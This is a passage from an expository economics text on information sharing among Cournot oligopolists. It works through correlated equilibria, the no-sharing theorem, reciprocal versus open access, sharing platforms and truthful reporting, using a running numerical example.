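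When marginal cost rises with output, each firm produces until its marginal cost equals the price it expects, so firms with different signals produce different amounts. Some units therefore cost more to make than they would have at a firm with a lower signal. Total output is also inefficient. Suppose the price falls by one for each unit of average output, and each firm's marginal cost rises by one for each unit of its own output. With perfect information, average output would rise by 1/2 for each unit of θ. If each firm has one signal as precise as the prior, it rises by only 1/3, however many firms there are. By the textbook chapter's formula, the market then loses a third of the surplus that comes from matching output to demand.

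According to the same chapter, capacity limits have much the same effect as steeply rising costs, so the constant-cost result is a poor guide to industries whose plants run near capacity. Vives adds that the market does as well as possible if each firm can use only its own information, so improving on it requires passing signals between firms. The results also hold when there are extra rounds of competition in which firms learn from past prices.

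### When firms pay for their signals

All of this treats signals as free. In Li, McKelvey and Page's *Optimal Research for Cournot Oligopolists* (1985), each firm first buys research at a cost of c per unit of precision. It can see how much its rivals bought but not what they found, and then it chooses its output. Each firm buys less research if c is higher, if it has more rivals, or if the prior is more precise. As more firms enter, total research approaches

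T = 1/√c − 2R

when this is positive, and zero otherwise. (The formula assumes a demand slope of one.) With R = 1 and c = 0.04, the limit is T = 3. Firms without number together buy only as much precision as three firms had in the running example.

Li's convergence result requires T to keep growing, but here it stops, and Li and colleagues point out that Palfrey's conclusion fails for this reason. With T = 3, the gap approaches 0.15 per unit of the average signal as n increases, more than twice the largest gap in the table above. The firms also generally buy a different amount of research than a planner who could pool all the findings and set output. At this cost the planner would buy a precision of about 2.5, less than the firms do, but at c = 0.1 the planner would buy slightly more than the firms.

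The textbook chapter concludes, by contrast, that with constant costs a large market ends up with the right amount of information. To get a large market, Li and colleagues add firms while keeping the number of buyers fixed, whereas the chapter adds buyers along with the firms. In a growing market a good forecast applies to more sales, so research is more profitable. If the demand slope flattens as buyers arrive, the formula of Li and colleagues implies that total research grows roughly with the square root of the number of firms.

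Costly research also changes the value of a free public forecast, because firms that receive one buy less information of their own. Ui (2022), in *Optimal and Robust Disclosure of Public Information*, works this out for a market of very many small firms. If α is the change in a firm's best action when everyone else's rises by one unit, and research costs the same per unit of precision, each unit of public precision displaces

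1 / (1 − α)

units of each firm's private precision, as long as the firms are still buying some. Under quantity competition α is negative. In the example with rising marginal costs it is −1, so a public forecast displaces half its own precision and each firm still ends up better informed. If research gets more expensive at the margin, the displacement is smaller.

*Impacts of Public Information on Flexible Information Acquisition* (Ui, 2022) reaches a similar conclusion when firms can choose any kind of signal and pay according to how much uncertainty it removes. More public information then reduces agents' total information only if their actions are strategic complements, which quantities normally are not.

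Even under quantity competition, however, the industry as a whole can end up with less information. In the limiting case above, with c = 0.04, suppose a statistics office publishes a free forecast with a precision of 1. This raises R from 1 to 2, and total research falls from 3 to 1. If pooled, the industry's information would now have a precision of 3 instead of 4, although each firm knows more than before because it has the forecast. The price strays further from cost, with a variance of 0.36 instead of 0.28. But spending on research falls from 0.12 to 0.04, and on balance buyers and firms together gain a little.

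The problem is worse for a pool of announcements, because the pool consists of the same research that it discourages. Suppose the two firms in the running example pay about 0.045 per unit of precision. If they keep their signals private, each buys a precision of 1, as the example has assumed so far. If they instead commit to announcing everything before they do any research, both will have the same estimate, and each firm's expected profit from it is one ninth of the variance that the pool explains, or (1 − 1/(1 + T))/9, where T is the pool's total precision. Another unit of research adds 1/(9(1 + T)²) to that profit, and this gain equals the cost when T is about 0.57.

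Together, the two firms now buy slightly more than half the precision that each used to buy alone. Their pooled estimate has a variance of 0.64, higher than the 0.50 each firm had when it kept its signal to itself and the 0.33 that the formula for free signals gives.

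## Why a shared signal differs from a correlating device

Firms that pool their demand signals produce the same output because they all act on the same number. If firms only needed a number that all of them could see, it would not have to be about demand. A coin toss would do just as well, and an industry could coordinate its output without market research. This kind of coordination works in some games, and game theory defines it precisely.

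### Correlated equilibrium

In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and each either drives on or swerves. *Extreme Equilibria* (Rudov, Sandomirskiy and Yariv, 2026) uses a version in which each driver gets 0 if both drive on and 3 if both swerve. If only one drives on, that driver gets 4 and the other gets 1. The game has three Nash equilibria. In two, one driver drives on and the other swerves. In the third, each driver tosses a private coin to decide and gets 2 on average.

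Now suppose a mediator picks one of three outcomes with equal probability: both swerve, only the first driver drives on, or only the second does. The mediator tells each driver what to do, but not what the other has heard. A driver who hears "drive on" knows that the other will swerve, and gets 4 by obeying, instead of 3 by swerving. A driver who hears "swerve" thinks the other is equally likely to swerve or drive on, so would get 2 on average from either choice. Neither driver gains by disobeying, and each now gets 8/3 on average.

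A correlated equilibrium is a probability distribution over combinations of actions such that each player, knowing the distribution and its own recommended action, does at least as well by following the recommendation as by taking any other action. Robert Aumann introduced the idea in 1974. Forges and Ray (2024) point out in *Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies* that Aumann's original version has no mediator. Players observe events outside the game, and each may see a different part of what happened.

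Private recommendations matter because, if both drivers could see that the mediator had picked "both swerve", each would drive on. A public coin toss can therefore only choose among Nash equilibria, for instance by deciding which driver has to swerve.

People seem to follow such advice when it is in their interest. In a Chicken experiment by Duffy and Feltovich, which Forges and Ray describe, subjects followed about 75% of the recommendations that formed a correlated equilibrium and 53% of those that did not.

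### Coin tosses in a Cournot market

In the running example, suppose for now that the firms have no signals, so both expect a demand intercept of 10. They watch a public coin toss before choosing their outputs. The toss does not change the market, which has only one Nash equilibrium, so each firm produces 10/3 whichever way the coin lands.

Private recommendations might still do better, as they do in Chicken. Liu (1996), in *Correlated equilibrium of cournot oligopoly competition*, proves that they cannot when demand is linear and each firm has a constant unit cost, even if the costs differ between firms. With two firms the proof takes a few lines. Let a mediator draw a pair of outputs from any distribution and tell each firm only its own. Let x and y be the amounts by which the outputs of firms 1 and 2 differ from 10/3. Firm 1 follows its recommendation only if 2q_1 = 10 − E[q_2 | q_1].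 Subtracting the same condition for the Nash outputs leaves the first line below, and firm 2's condition gives the other:

2x = −E[y | x]

2y = −E[x | y]

Multiply the first line by x and average over all draws, which gives 2E[x²] = −E[xy]. Multiplying the other line by y gives 2E[y²] = −E[xy] in the same way. Adding the two results and rearranging,

E[x²] + E[y²] + E[(x + y)²] = 0

No square is negative, so all three averages are zero. Both firms produce their Nash output in every draw.

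The two conditions also explain why coordination breaks down. Firm 1 will produce one unit more than its Nash output only if it expects firm 2 to produce two units less. But firm 2 will produce two units less only if it expects firm 1 to produce four units more, and so on without end.

The same steps work for any number of firms if we replace x + y with the sum of all the deviations. They also work when the firms have private demand signals, provided that the device is independent of both demand and the signals. A firm then learns nothing from the device about θ or its rival's signal, so both drop out when we subtract the usual equilibrium condition, and we get the same two lines as above.

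Other results cover more markets. Yi (1997) shows that linear demand and weakly convex costs are enough, whether or not the firms' products differ. (Costs are weakly convex if an extra unit never gets cheaper to make as output rises.) Neyman (1997) extended Liu's result to a large class of potential games, in which a single function tracks every player's incentives. In the running example that function is

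10(q_1 + q_2) − q_1² − q_2² − q_1 q_2

When one firm changes its output, the potential function changes by exactly as much as that firm's profit. The function is concave with a single peak at the Nash outputs, so there is no other correlated equilibrium. Ui (2008) extended this result from potential games to a wider class of concave games.

### Markets in which a coin toss does help

The proof assumes that outputs are positive, that firms can adjust them freely and that demand and costs have the right shape. The assumption of positive outputs matters least. When a firm follows a recommendation to produce nothing, its first-order condition becomes an inequality, because it might prefer a negative output if that were possible. The sum of squares still cannot be positive, so the conclusion holds.

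The assumption that firms can choose any output matters more. Suppose each firm in the running example can build only a small plant that makes 2 units or a large one that makes 5. Two large plants drive the price to zero. If only one firm builds a large plant, it earns 15 and the other earns 6. If both build small plants, each earns 12. This is Chicken again, and private recommendations now help. If the mediator picks "both small" half the time and each unequal pair a quarter of the time, both firms are willing to follow the recommendations. Each earns 11.25 on average, slightly more than the 11.11 it would earn if both could choose any output.

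The result can also fail when production has a fixed cost. Suppose the firms can again choose any output, but each must pay 15 to produce anything. Two active firms would each lose money. A lone firm produces 5 and earns 10, and its rival would lose money by producing too. Either firm can be the lone producer, so there are two such equilibria, and a public coin can decide between them. The firms' outputs then have a correlation of −1, whereas pooled demand signals give a correlation of 1.

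If demand is not linear, a firm's expected price depends on the spread of its rival's output as well as the average, and the proof no longer applies. If demand is curved enough, the market can have several Nash equilibria, and a coin toss can then determine which one the firms play. Small departures from the assumptions are less worrying. Viossat shows in *Is Having a Unique Equilibrium Robust?* (2009) that a game with finitely many actions and only one correlated equilibrium still has only one after a small change in payoffs.

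Rudov and colleagues give a more general account of where correlation helps. They call a Nash equilibrium extreme if it is not a mixture of two other correlated equilibria. If a Nash equilibrium is not extreme, some other correlated equilibrium does better for almost any goal, such as total profit. They prove that in almost every game with finitely many actions, a Nash equilibrium is extreme if and only if at most two players randomise.

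Suppose each of n players has two actions. Obedience then imposes at most two conditions per player, so by a standard result in linear programming an extreme equilibrium uses at most 2n + 1 combinations of actions. If all players randomise independently, all 2^n combinations occur. With three players there are eight combinations, but an extreme equilibrium can use at most seven, so an equilibrium in which all three randomise independently cannot be extreme.

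So if a game has only one correlated equilibrium, either nobody randomises in it or exactly two players do. In a Cournot market nobody randomises, so the firms have no random choices to coordinate. Firms that compete on price may randomise, and Rudov and colleagues mention markets with search frictions, where firms randomise their prices so that rivals cannot systematically undercut them. With three or more such firms, some correlated equilibrium almost always gives higher total profits than randomising independently. (The paper calls this a welfare gain, but it counts only the players' welfare, and customers are not players here.) With two players, whether correlation raises the total payoff depends on the game. The equilibrium in which both drivers toss coins is extreme, yet the mediator still raises their total payoff from 4 to 16/3.

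### Committing to a device

Gerard-Varet and Moulin (1978), in *Correlation and duopoly*, found that correlation can raise duopolists' profits if each firm decides whether to commit to the device before the draw. If a firm commits, the device sets its output. If it refuses, it chooses its own output without learning the draw, while its rival follows the device. When every player is willing to commit, game theorists now call the outcome a coarse correlated equilibrium. On average, committing has to be at least as profitable as refusing, but a firm may still have to carry out an instruction that it regrets.

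This does not help in the running example. Suppose a coin toss decides which firm produces the monopoly output of 5 while the other produces nothing. Each firm would earn 12.5 on average, which is more than 11.11. But a firm that refused the coin toss could produce 3.75 against an average rival output of 2.5 and earn 14.06. Adding the two firms' conditions for accepting a device, much as in the proof above, shows that total output must be 20/3 in every draw. The device can move output from one firm to the other, but average profits stay the same.

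*Robust Quantitative Comparative Statics for a Multimarket Paradox* (Harks and von Falkenhausen, 2018) finds more generally that coarse correlated equilibria are "essentially unique" when prices are linear and costs are convex. *Delegation in Strategic Environments and Equilibrium Uniqueness* (2026) gives a short proof that there is exactly one when costs are strictly convex.

Yet Moulin, Ray and Sen Gupta (2013), in *Improving Nash by Coarse Correlation*, report substantial gains in some Cournot duopolies where correlated equilibrium offers none. Falling unit costs can produce such gains. Suppose each extra unit lowers a firm's average cost by 1/3, so that firm 1's profit is q_1(10 − (2/3)q_1 − q_2). In the Nash equilibrium, each firm produces 4.29 and earns 12.24. If a coin toss instead decides which firm produces the monopoly output of 7.5 while the other produces nothing, each earns 18.75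 on average. A firm that refused to commit to this arrangement before the toss could earn at most 14.65, so both would commit.

The Nash outcome is still the only correlated equilibrium in this market. A firm that lost the toss would produce 1.875 units instead of none if it were free to choose, so something must bind it to its promise to produce nothing. Sharing demand data leaves firms free to choose their own output.

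### Why announcements work

An announcement moves outputs together only because it contains news about demand. When both firms have announced, they expect an intercept of 10 + μ, and the proof still holds with 10 + μ in place of 10. Each firm therefore produces (10 + μ)/3, whatever else they both observe.

An investigator could in principle test this by looking only at months in which the pool gave the same estimate. If the pool contains everything the firms know about demand, their outputs should not vary across those months, so no correlation remains. The correlation of 1 found earlier comes entirely from changes in the pool. In real data, outputs would still vary because of each firm's own costs and mistakes, but this variation should be unrelated across firms unless they also share cost shocks.

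The test depends on how well the investigator knows the pool. Suppose the firms read a public forecast with a precision of 1 and also have private signals. In months with the same forecast, their outputs still have a correlation of 1/3, because both private signals contain the part of θ that the forecast missed. Correlation that remains when the pool is held fixed may therefore mean that the firms have an agreement, or just that they know something not in the pool.

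### Recommendations that depend on demand

So far the mediator's recommendations have contained no information about demand. Bergemann and Morris (2013), in *Robust Predictions in Games with Incomplete Information*, let the mediator base its recommendations on θ. A Bayes correlated equilibrium is a joint distribution of actions and the unknown state θ that meets two conditions. A player who knows only its recommended action must have no reason to choose another, and the state's distribution must match the players' prior beliefs.

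They show that the Bayes correlated equilibria of a game are exactly the outcomes that could arise in a Bayesian Nash equilibrium under some information structure, meaning some specification of what each player knows. If a mediator replaces each firm's signal with a recommendation to produce what the firm would have produced after seeing it, the firm obeys. That output was best given each signal that leads to it, so it is also best on average over those signals. Conversely, the recommendations in a Bayes correlated equilibrium are themselves signals, and obeying them is a Bayesian Nash equilibrium. The mediator is therefore only a device for calculation, and nobody in the market has to know θ.

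In markets with linear best responses and normal distributions, two correlations describe every symmetric equilibrium of this kind: ρ between the firms' outputs, and ρ_θ between a firm's output and the demand shock. With the numbers of the running example, the standard deviation of a firm's output is

½ρ_θ / (1 + ½ρ)

Without announcements, ρ is 0.5 and ρ_θ is 0.71, and the formula gives the 0.28 found earlier. The model fixes average output, as before, but restricts the correlations much less. With two firms, ρ must be at least 2ρ_θ² − 1, because two outputs that both follow demand closely must also follow each other. Bergemann and Morris conclude that one cannot tell from data on actions and states whether actions are strategic substitutes or complements without knowing something about the players' information.

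They also separate the effects of public and private information. The table applies their formulas to the running example, with a public forecast and one private signal per firm:

| Precision of each private signal | Precision of public forecast | Correlation between outputs | Correlation of output with demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.94 | 0.91 |
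| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.85 | 0.91 |

A better public forecast mainly makes outputs more alike. Better private signals bring output closer to demand, but they first lower the correlation between outputs and then raise it. If the forecast has a precision of 1 and the firms have no private signals, the correlation is 1. It falls to 0.76 when they get signals with a precision of 1, because their information now differs, and rises to 0.85 when the signals are good enough for both firms to be nearly right about θ.

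### The best information policy for firms

In Clarke's and Li's models, all firms that read the pool see the same information. Bergemann and Morris allow the pool to send each firm a different message.

Their market has very many small firms with rising marginal costs. Let α again be the change in a firm's best output when everyone else's rises by one unit, and let w be the weight that a firm gives its own signal when it estimates θ. The policy that earns the firms the most depends on these two numbers:

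- If α is −1 or higher, the pool should tell every firm everything.
- If α is below −1 and −1/α is greater than w, the pool should send each firm its own noisy version of the average signal, with errors that are independent across firms.
- If α is below −1 and −1/α is no greater than w, the pool should tell the firms nothing.

Firms gain when their output follows demand more closely and lose when it moves more closely with their rivals' output. A public message increases both correlations. Signals with separate errors let a firm learn about demand without making its output more like its rivals' than necessary.

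If α = −1.5 and signals are as precise as the prior, then w is 1/2 and −1/α is 2/3. With so many firms, the average signal reveals θ exactly. The best policy gives each firm this average plus a separately drawn error with variance 1, which is equivalent to one extra private signal. The part of profit that comes from responding to demand is then only about 2% higher than with no disclosure and 4% higher than with full disclosure.

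Bergemann and Morris say their results carry over to a finite number of firms with some modifications, but the thresholds do not hold for two firms. In the running example, α is −1/2, yet the firms earn less with full disclosure than with none.

Two firms with no signals of their own can still do better than either extreme if someone who knows θ chooses what they learn. This person draws a random number z, independent of demand and with variance 1/4, and tells firm 1 θ/2 + z and firm 2 θ/2 − z. The two messages are independent and add up to θ, like the regional shocks in the earlier example, so the outputs are again uncorrelated.

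Each firm's expected profit is then 0.125 higher than if neither knew anything about θ. If both knew θ exactly, the gain would be 0.111. No other symmetric policy with normally distributed messages gives them more. The random number z contains no information about demand, and on its own it would have no effect on output. It is useful here because it hides from each firm what the other knows.

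## Whether a firm gains by announcing

A trade association can pool only the signals its members are willing to send, and a firm that sends one helps its competitors. We can use the output rules from the running example to check whether the firm also helps itself. If neither firm had any information about demand, each would earn 100/9, or about 11.11, on average. The table shows how much more than this each firm earns under open access, with firm 1's gain first.

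| | Firm 2 stays silent | Firm 2 announces |
|---|---|---|
| Firm 1 stays silent | 0.080, 0.080 | 0.097, 0.056 |
| Firm 1 announces | 0.056, 0.097 | 0.074, 0.074 |

Each firm earns more by staying silent, whatever the other does. Each also earns more when both are silent than when both announce, so this is not a prisoner's dilemma.

Full sharing lowers each firm's profit by only 0.006, about a twentieth of one per cent. If the standard deviations of the shock and the noise both tripled, the loss would be nine times as large, but still about half of one per cent. A membership fee or the risk of an antitrust case could easily matter more.

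### Why firms want their output to vary

When a firm chooses its best output q, it expects a price of a + E[θ] − E[R] − q = q, so its expected profit is q². Averaged over all possible signals, this is the square of average output plus the variance of output. Average output is 10/3 whatever the firms know, so information changes profit only through the variance. Kirby proves that firms with rising costs, however many there are, also prefer sharing exactly when it makes each firm's own output more variable.

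Varying output is profitable because the firm sells more in months when the price is high. An announcement reduces this advantage because the rival also expands in good months, so the price rises less and the announcer expands less. The variance of firm 1's output falls from 0.080 to 0.056.

Kirby divides the effect of sharing into three parts, which we can calculate in turn. If only firm 1's signal becomes as accurate as the two signals pooled, firm 1's gain rises from 0.080 to 0.112. If firm 2's signal then improves equally, with errors still independent of firm 1's, firm 1's gain falls to 0.094. Finally, if both firms see the same signal instead of two equally accurate ones, it falls to 0.074. Better estimates for both firms therefore raise firm 1's gain by 0.014, but seeing the same signal lowers it by 0.020.

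### The no-sharing theorem

Silence wins in many markets besides this one. The standard result assumes that:

- all firms face the same demand shock
- they sell identical goods, and demand is linear
- each extra unit costs the same to make
- estimates of demand are linear in the signals
- every firm can read the pool, whether or not it contributes
- firms decide whether to announce before they see their signals.

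Under these conditions no firm announces. Li proves that if firms must release all or none of their information, each does better by staying silent, however many others announce. If they can release any part of it, the only symmetric equilibrium is for all of them to stay silent. Gal-Or (1985) also lets firms choose how much to reveal, and finds that correlation between the signals doesn't change this result. In the earlier example, where half of each firm's noise came from a common source, each firm gains 0.066 if both are silent and 0.063 if both announce.

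Clarke compares an industry in which all firms share with one in which none do, and finds that sharing never benefits every firm. A firm with a poor signal may want to share, but a better-informed rival would then lose by it. Side payments rarely help. Suppose firm 1 knows demand exactly and firm 2's signal explains 70% of the variance in demand. Sharing would raise firm 2's gain by 0.047 and lower firm 1's by 0.044, so firm 2 could just afford to buy firm 1's information. According to Clarke, such deals are possible only between two firms, one with an accuracy above 0.96 and the other above 0.57.

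These results contradict *Fulfilled Expectations Cournot Duopoly with Information Acquisition and Release* (Novshek and Sonnenschein, 1982), which concludes that firms are indifferent to complete sharing. Its method is consistent only with noiseless signals, a point Clarke credits to Vives, but its result is still a good approximation when signals are very accurate. If the noise variance in the running example were 0.01, each firm would gain 0.1107 without sharing and 0.1106 with it. The loss from sharing is largest, at 0.0060, when the noise variance is about 1.25, so the running example is close to the worst case.

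Li concludes that the difference also vanishes as the number of firms grows. The absolute difference does, but only because each firm's profit shrinks as well. With the running example's signals, each of n firms gains 2/(n + 3)² by responding to demand if nobody shares and n/(n + 1)³ if everyone does. For large n, sharing cuts this gain nearly in half.

### Deciding after seeing the signal

The result changes if firms cannot commit in advance. Darrough (1993) finds that firms that compete in quantities and are uncertain about demand then disclose virtually all their private information, because of the unravelling described earlier, which starts with the firms that have low signals.

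In the running example, each firm would earn 0.074 instead of 0.080. Both would gain from a binding promise to say nothing, whereas firms are usually pictured as struggling to exchange information. Darrough concludes that mandatory disclosure rules have the most effect where firms want to commit to silence in advance and would disclose little voluntarily afterwards.

### Differentiated goods

Suppose the two firms' products differ, so that firm 1's price is 10 + θ − q_1 − γq_2, where γ ranges from 0 (the firms do not compete) to 1 (the goods are identical). Vives studies this case in *Duopoly information equilibrium*. Pooling raises both firms' profits at every level of noise if γ is below 2/3, and at no level if γ is above about 0.83. Between those values, the result depends on the noise. With the running example's noise, pooling raises both firms' profits if γ is below 0.73.

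Here are the gains from responding to demand for identical goods and for γ = 1/2:

| | Identical goods | Differentiated goods (γ = 1/2) |
|---|---|---|
| Both silent | 0.080 | 0.099 |
| Only one announces: the announcer | 0.056 | 0.080 |
| Only one announces: the listener | 0.097 | 0.122 |
| Both announce | 0.074 | 0.107 |

With differentiated goods, the firms face a prisoner's dilemma. Both would gain if both announced, but under open access each still does better by staying silent. Sharing raises profits because a rival's response to a firm's news affects that firm's price less than it would with identical goods, while the better demand estimate is worth just as much.

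Raith (1996) extends this to n firms. Currarini and Feri state the condition in terms of a ratio, the effect of a rival's output on a firm's price divided by the effect of the firm's own output. If this ratio is below 2/(n + 1), pooling is profitable however noisy the signals are. With five firms the cutoff is 1/3, so the goods must be quite different to meet the condition. Raith also proves that under open access, announcing is never worthwhile, however differentiated the goods are, if the firms face a common demand shock and their outputs are strategic substitutes.

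### Rising marginal costs

Kirby keeps the goods identical but lets a firm's cost be d times the square of its output, so marginal cost rises by 2d with each unit. For two firms this has the same effect on profits as differentiation. Expanding gets more expensive, so rivals respond less to good news, and mistakes in output cost more. If b is the slope of demand and G is the accuracy of one signal, pooling raises every firm's profit when

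d ≥ (b/2) × (√(n(1 + (n − 1)G)) − 1)

With two firms, b = 1 and G = 0.5, the threshold is about 0.37. At that threshold, marginal cost is roughly two-fifths of the price at average output. With five firms, the threshold rises to 1.44 because each firm's news reaches more competitors.

Kirby tests whether new entrants compete away the gain from sharing by adding a fixed cost and letting firms enter until profits are zero. In one of her examples, the market then supports about 5.92 firms with sharing and 5.88 without, so sharing is still valuable, but the gain goes to supporting slightly more firms.

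In Kirby's model, consumers gain from sharing for any value of d, since their surplus rises with the variance of total output. In the running example, they gain 0.028 when both firms announce, while the two firms together lose 0.012. Kirby suggests this may be why government agencies, rather than trade associations, often produce industry statistics.

### Private costs and price competition

Sharing private cost information has the opposite effect. In the earlier example with independent private costs, suppose that each cost has a variance of 1. Each firm then gains 0.25 if neither announces its cost and 0.56 if both do. If only one does, it gains 0.44 and its rival gains 0.36. Announcing is therefore the dominant strategy.

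Currarini and Feri explain the difference with two effects that Raith identifies. When a firm discloses a signal, its rivals may learn more about their own profit functions, which hurts the firm if actions are strategic substitutes and helps it if they are complements. The rivals may also learn more about the disclosing firm's profit function, which always helps that firm. If firm 1 announces a low cost, firm 2 learns nothing about its own cost but cuts its output, so firm 1 can expand at a better price. If firm 1 announces strong demand, firm 2 learns that its own market is strong too and produces more.

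A firm's incentive to announce therefore depends less on whether the uncertainty is about demand or cost than on what a rival can learn from the firm's signal about the rival's own demand or cost. If each firm had its own demand shock and knew it exactly, the firms would want to announce their shocks, just as they do with costs.

When firms compete in prices and face a common demand shock, both of Raith's effects favour disclosure. A firm that reports strong demand leads its rivals to charge more, which benefits the firm but may hurt consumers. In Vives's duopoly model, better information raises total surplus when firms choose quantities and lowers it when they choose prices.

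### Prices that cannot fall below zero

Nearly all these models allow negative prices. These almost never occur in the running example, but they could matter in an industry where demand sometimes collapses. Malueg and Tsutsui (1998), in *Oligopoly Information Exchange when Non‐negative Price and Output Constraints may Bind*, consider a duopoly with identical goods and constant unit costs. They find that when price and output cannot be negative, sharing can be profitable for the firms and can reduce social welfare, the reverse of the standard results.

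Lagerlöf (2003), in *Insisting on a Non-Negative Price*, explains how the welfare result can arise. The demand intercept is high or low with equal probability, and all firms have the same information, so he compares markets where every firm knows demand with markets where none does. A firm that doesn't know demand can produce a lot at little risk, because the most it can lose is its production costs. If it knew demand, it would produce less on average.

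Suppose the demand intercept is either 13.5 or 6.5, and two firms with a unit cost of 0.3 don't know which. By Lagerlöf's formulas, each produces 4.3. When the intercept is 6.5, the price is zero because buyers would not take all 8.6 units even for free. Each firm earns 9.2 on average. If both knew the intercept, each would earn 11.8 on average, but consumers would lose more than the firms gained, so total surplus would fall from 47.5 to 47.3.

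The constraint can also create a second equilibrium. If the unit cost is 1 and the intercept is 13.3 or 6.7, each firm producing 3 units is an equilibrium, and so is each producing about 3.8. A firm that expects its rivals to flood the market in the bad state bases its output only on the good state, where a large output is profitable. Both problems disappear as the number of firms grows, and they matter less when unit costs are a larger part of the price.

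### Open and reciprocal access

Vives and Kirby agree on when pooling raises profits, but Vives finds that firms will not pool even then, while Kirby finds that they will. They differ because Vives assumes open access and Kirby assumes reciprocal access. With two firms, a firm that leaves a reciprocal scheme ends the exchange. In the example with γ = 1/2, it would earn 0.099 instead of 0.107, so it stays. Kirby proves that whenever sharing is better for all firms than not sharing, no firm wants to leave a reciprocal scheme that includes everyone.

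The reverse does not hold, as the running example with more firms shows. The figures are each firm's gain from responding to demand. The last two columns are for a firm that does not share when all the others do.

| Firms | Nobody shares | Everyone shares | One firm leaves, reciprocal access | One firm stays silent, open access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0800 | 0.0741 | 0.0800 | 0.0972 |
| 3 | 0.0556 | 0.0469 | 0.0488 | 0.0625 |
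| 4 | 0.0408 | 0.0320 | 0.0324 | 0.0425 |
| 5 | 0.0313 | 0.0231 | 0.0230 | 0.0306 |
| 10 | 0.0118 | 0.0075 | 0.0071 | 0.0097 |

Under open access, a firm always does better by staying silent. Under reciprocal access, it does better by leaving the sharing arrangement if there are up to four firms, but not if there are five. By Kirby's formulas, each of five firms gains 0.02315 if all share, and a firm that left would gain 0.02296. It would keep its signal private, but it would compete with four firms that know much more.

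Yet each of the five would gain 0.03125 if nobody shared. All of them would prefer to dissolve the association, but none wants to leave while the others stay. There is also an equilibrium in which no firm shares, because a firm that contributes to a pool nobody else has joined gets back only its own signal. So the existence of a reciprocal scheme does not show that its members profit from it.

Liu and Rahimian calculate how noisy signals can be before full sharing under reciprocal access stops being self-sustaining. The noise variance can be at most 0.47 times the variance of the shock with three firms, 0.87 times with four and 1.07 times with five. The limit rises to about 1.62 as the number of firms grows. With two firms selling identical goods, full sharing is not self-sustaining at any level of noise.

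### Sharing with only some rivals

Firms can also exchange signals in pairs without telling the rest of the industry. Currarini and Feri study networks of such agreements and call a network pairwise stable if no firm wants to cut a link and no two unlinked firms both want to add one.

Suppose each firm observes a separate part of the demand shock, like the regional shocks in the earlier example, and each part has a variance of 1. A part known to m firms is worth 1/(m + 1)² to each of them. A firm that shares with nobody gains 0.25, and two firms that swap signals gain 0.22 each, so no pair wants to start sharing. But if three firms are all linked by such swaps, each gains 0.188 and would gain only 0.174 after cutting one link. The complete network is therefore pairwise stable. This result depends on firms cutting one link at a time, because a firm that cut both of its links would gain 0.25.

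Sharing in pairs works better when the signals are correlated, because two firms that swap signals then also learn about all the other firms' signals. They can use this to predict those firms' output without revealing anything to them. This advantage grows with the number of firms outside the pair. In the running example, two firms among seven would lose slightly by swapping signals, but two among eight would gain.

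With four firms, a pair gains by sharing signals only if the correlation between signals is above 0.75. Four firms that all share with one another will keep doing so if the correlation is above 0.53, which matches the cutoff that Liu and Rahimian find for reciprocal pools. Currarini and Feri also find that when the correlation is above 0.71, three firms may share and exclude the fourth, since they can already infer enough about its signal from their own.

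### Platforms that add noise or a forecast

A firm that is reluctant to reveal its signal might agree to reveal a noisy version of it. Liu and Rahimian study a platform that adds noise and sends its estimate only to firms that contributed.

In a duopoly with identical goods, adding noise to the reports is never enough to make sharing worthwhile. In the running example, joining costs each firm 0.0059 when the reports contain no noise. If the platform adds noise with a variance of 1, the cost falls to 0.0037, and with a variance of 10 it falls to 0.0005. The noise protects the firm but also makes its rival's report less useful.

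The platform does better if it has its own demand signal, because a firm that stays out does not see that signal while its rival does. In the running example, the platform's signal needs to be only about a fifth as precise as a firm's own for joining to be the better choice when the rival joins.

The platform can leave both firms worse off. Suppose its signal is 0.4 times as precise as a firm's. Each firm gains 0.078 if both join and 0.080 if neither does. If only one joins, it gains 0.095 and its rival gains 0.073. Both therefore join, and both end up slightly worse off than if the platform did not exist. The platform makes them better off only if its signal is at least 0.57 times as precise as theirs.

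If the platform's signal is too poor to attract firms on its own, the platform can attract them by adding enough noise to their reports. A firm then gets the platform's forecast while revealing almost nothing, but this largely defeats the purpose of a pool. Liu and Rahimian find that firms' profits and consumer surplus both fall as noise increases, so the platform should add only as much as it needs to attract firms. Even then, for some parameters, total surplus is lower than with no sharing.

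### Shocks that some firms miss

*Supply Chain Information Sharing among Competitors* (Çelik, Çavdar and Pazour, 2026) models demand information differently. A shock of known size occurs with some probability, and each firm either detects it for certain or notices nothing. There are no false alarms. Firms decide whether to join a reciprocal information-sharing platform before they know which of them will detect the shock.

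Two identical firms join if costs rise steeply enough, if firms are likely enough to detect a shock, or if shocks are common enough. Costs rise steeply enough when the coefficient d is at least 0.21 times the slope of demand, which is also Kirby's threshold for two firms with almost worthless signals.

These last two conditions can hold even when marginal costs are almost constant, where the no-sharing theorem would predict that firms don't share. Once one firm detects a shock, a second firm's report adds nothing, so estimates are no longer linear in the signals. With constant costs, sharing is profitable at any shock probability if each firm detects at least 30% of shocks.

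We can check this with a shock that raises the demand intercept by one unit and occurs a fifth of the time. If each firm detects half of these shocks, pooling raises its expected profit by about 0.0006. If each detects only a fifth, pooling lowers it by about 0.0002. A firm that rarely detects shocks has a valuable advantage when it does, and pooling removes that advantage. When detection is common, both firms have often seen the shock without knowing that the other has, so they produce too much if they don't pool.

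As in Clarke's model, the better-informed firm is more reluctant to join. If the firms differ only in cost, the high-cost firm is more reluctant, because its rival can expand more cheaply in response to the same news.

Çelik and colleagues also solve cases with three firms and four markets numerically. When all three firms serve every market and one detects 75% of shocks while the others detect 50%, the two weaker firms share with each other and the stronger one stays out. If all three are equally good at detecting shocks, they nearly always share, except when they serve every market, shocks are small and each firm detects only a quarter of them.

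## Whether announcements are truthful

Members of a trade association might agree to pool their signals and then send false ones. Nearly all the results so far assume this doesn't happen. Kirby, following Clarke, assumes that "firms reveal the true value of their private signals", and Liu and Rahimian add noise to the reports only after firms have filed them accurately. Natarajan, Kostamis and Mersereau, in *Strategic Demand Information Sharing Between Competitors*, give the usual reason for this assumption, which is that a commitment to share means little unless firms also share truthfully.

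Stadler (2012), in *Simultaneous Signaling in Markets with Private Demand Information*, objects that this leaves out the crucial question of whether firms would report truthfully. The earlier models either let firms bind themselves in advance or rely on an outside body that passes on only true information, and he doubts that such a body would emerge in a competitive market. Trade associations do exist, but the ones Kirby describes collect sales figures, which an accountant can check, unlike a firm's private estimate of next year's demand.

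### The gain from a lie

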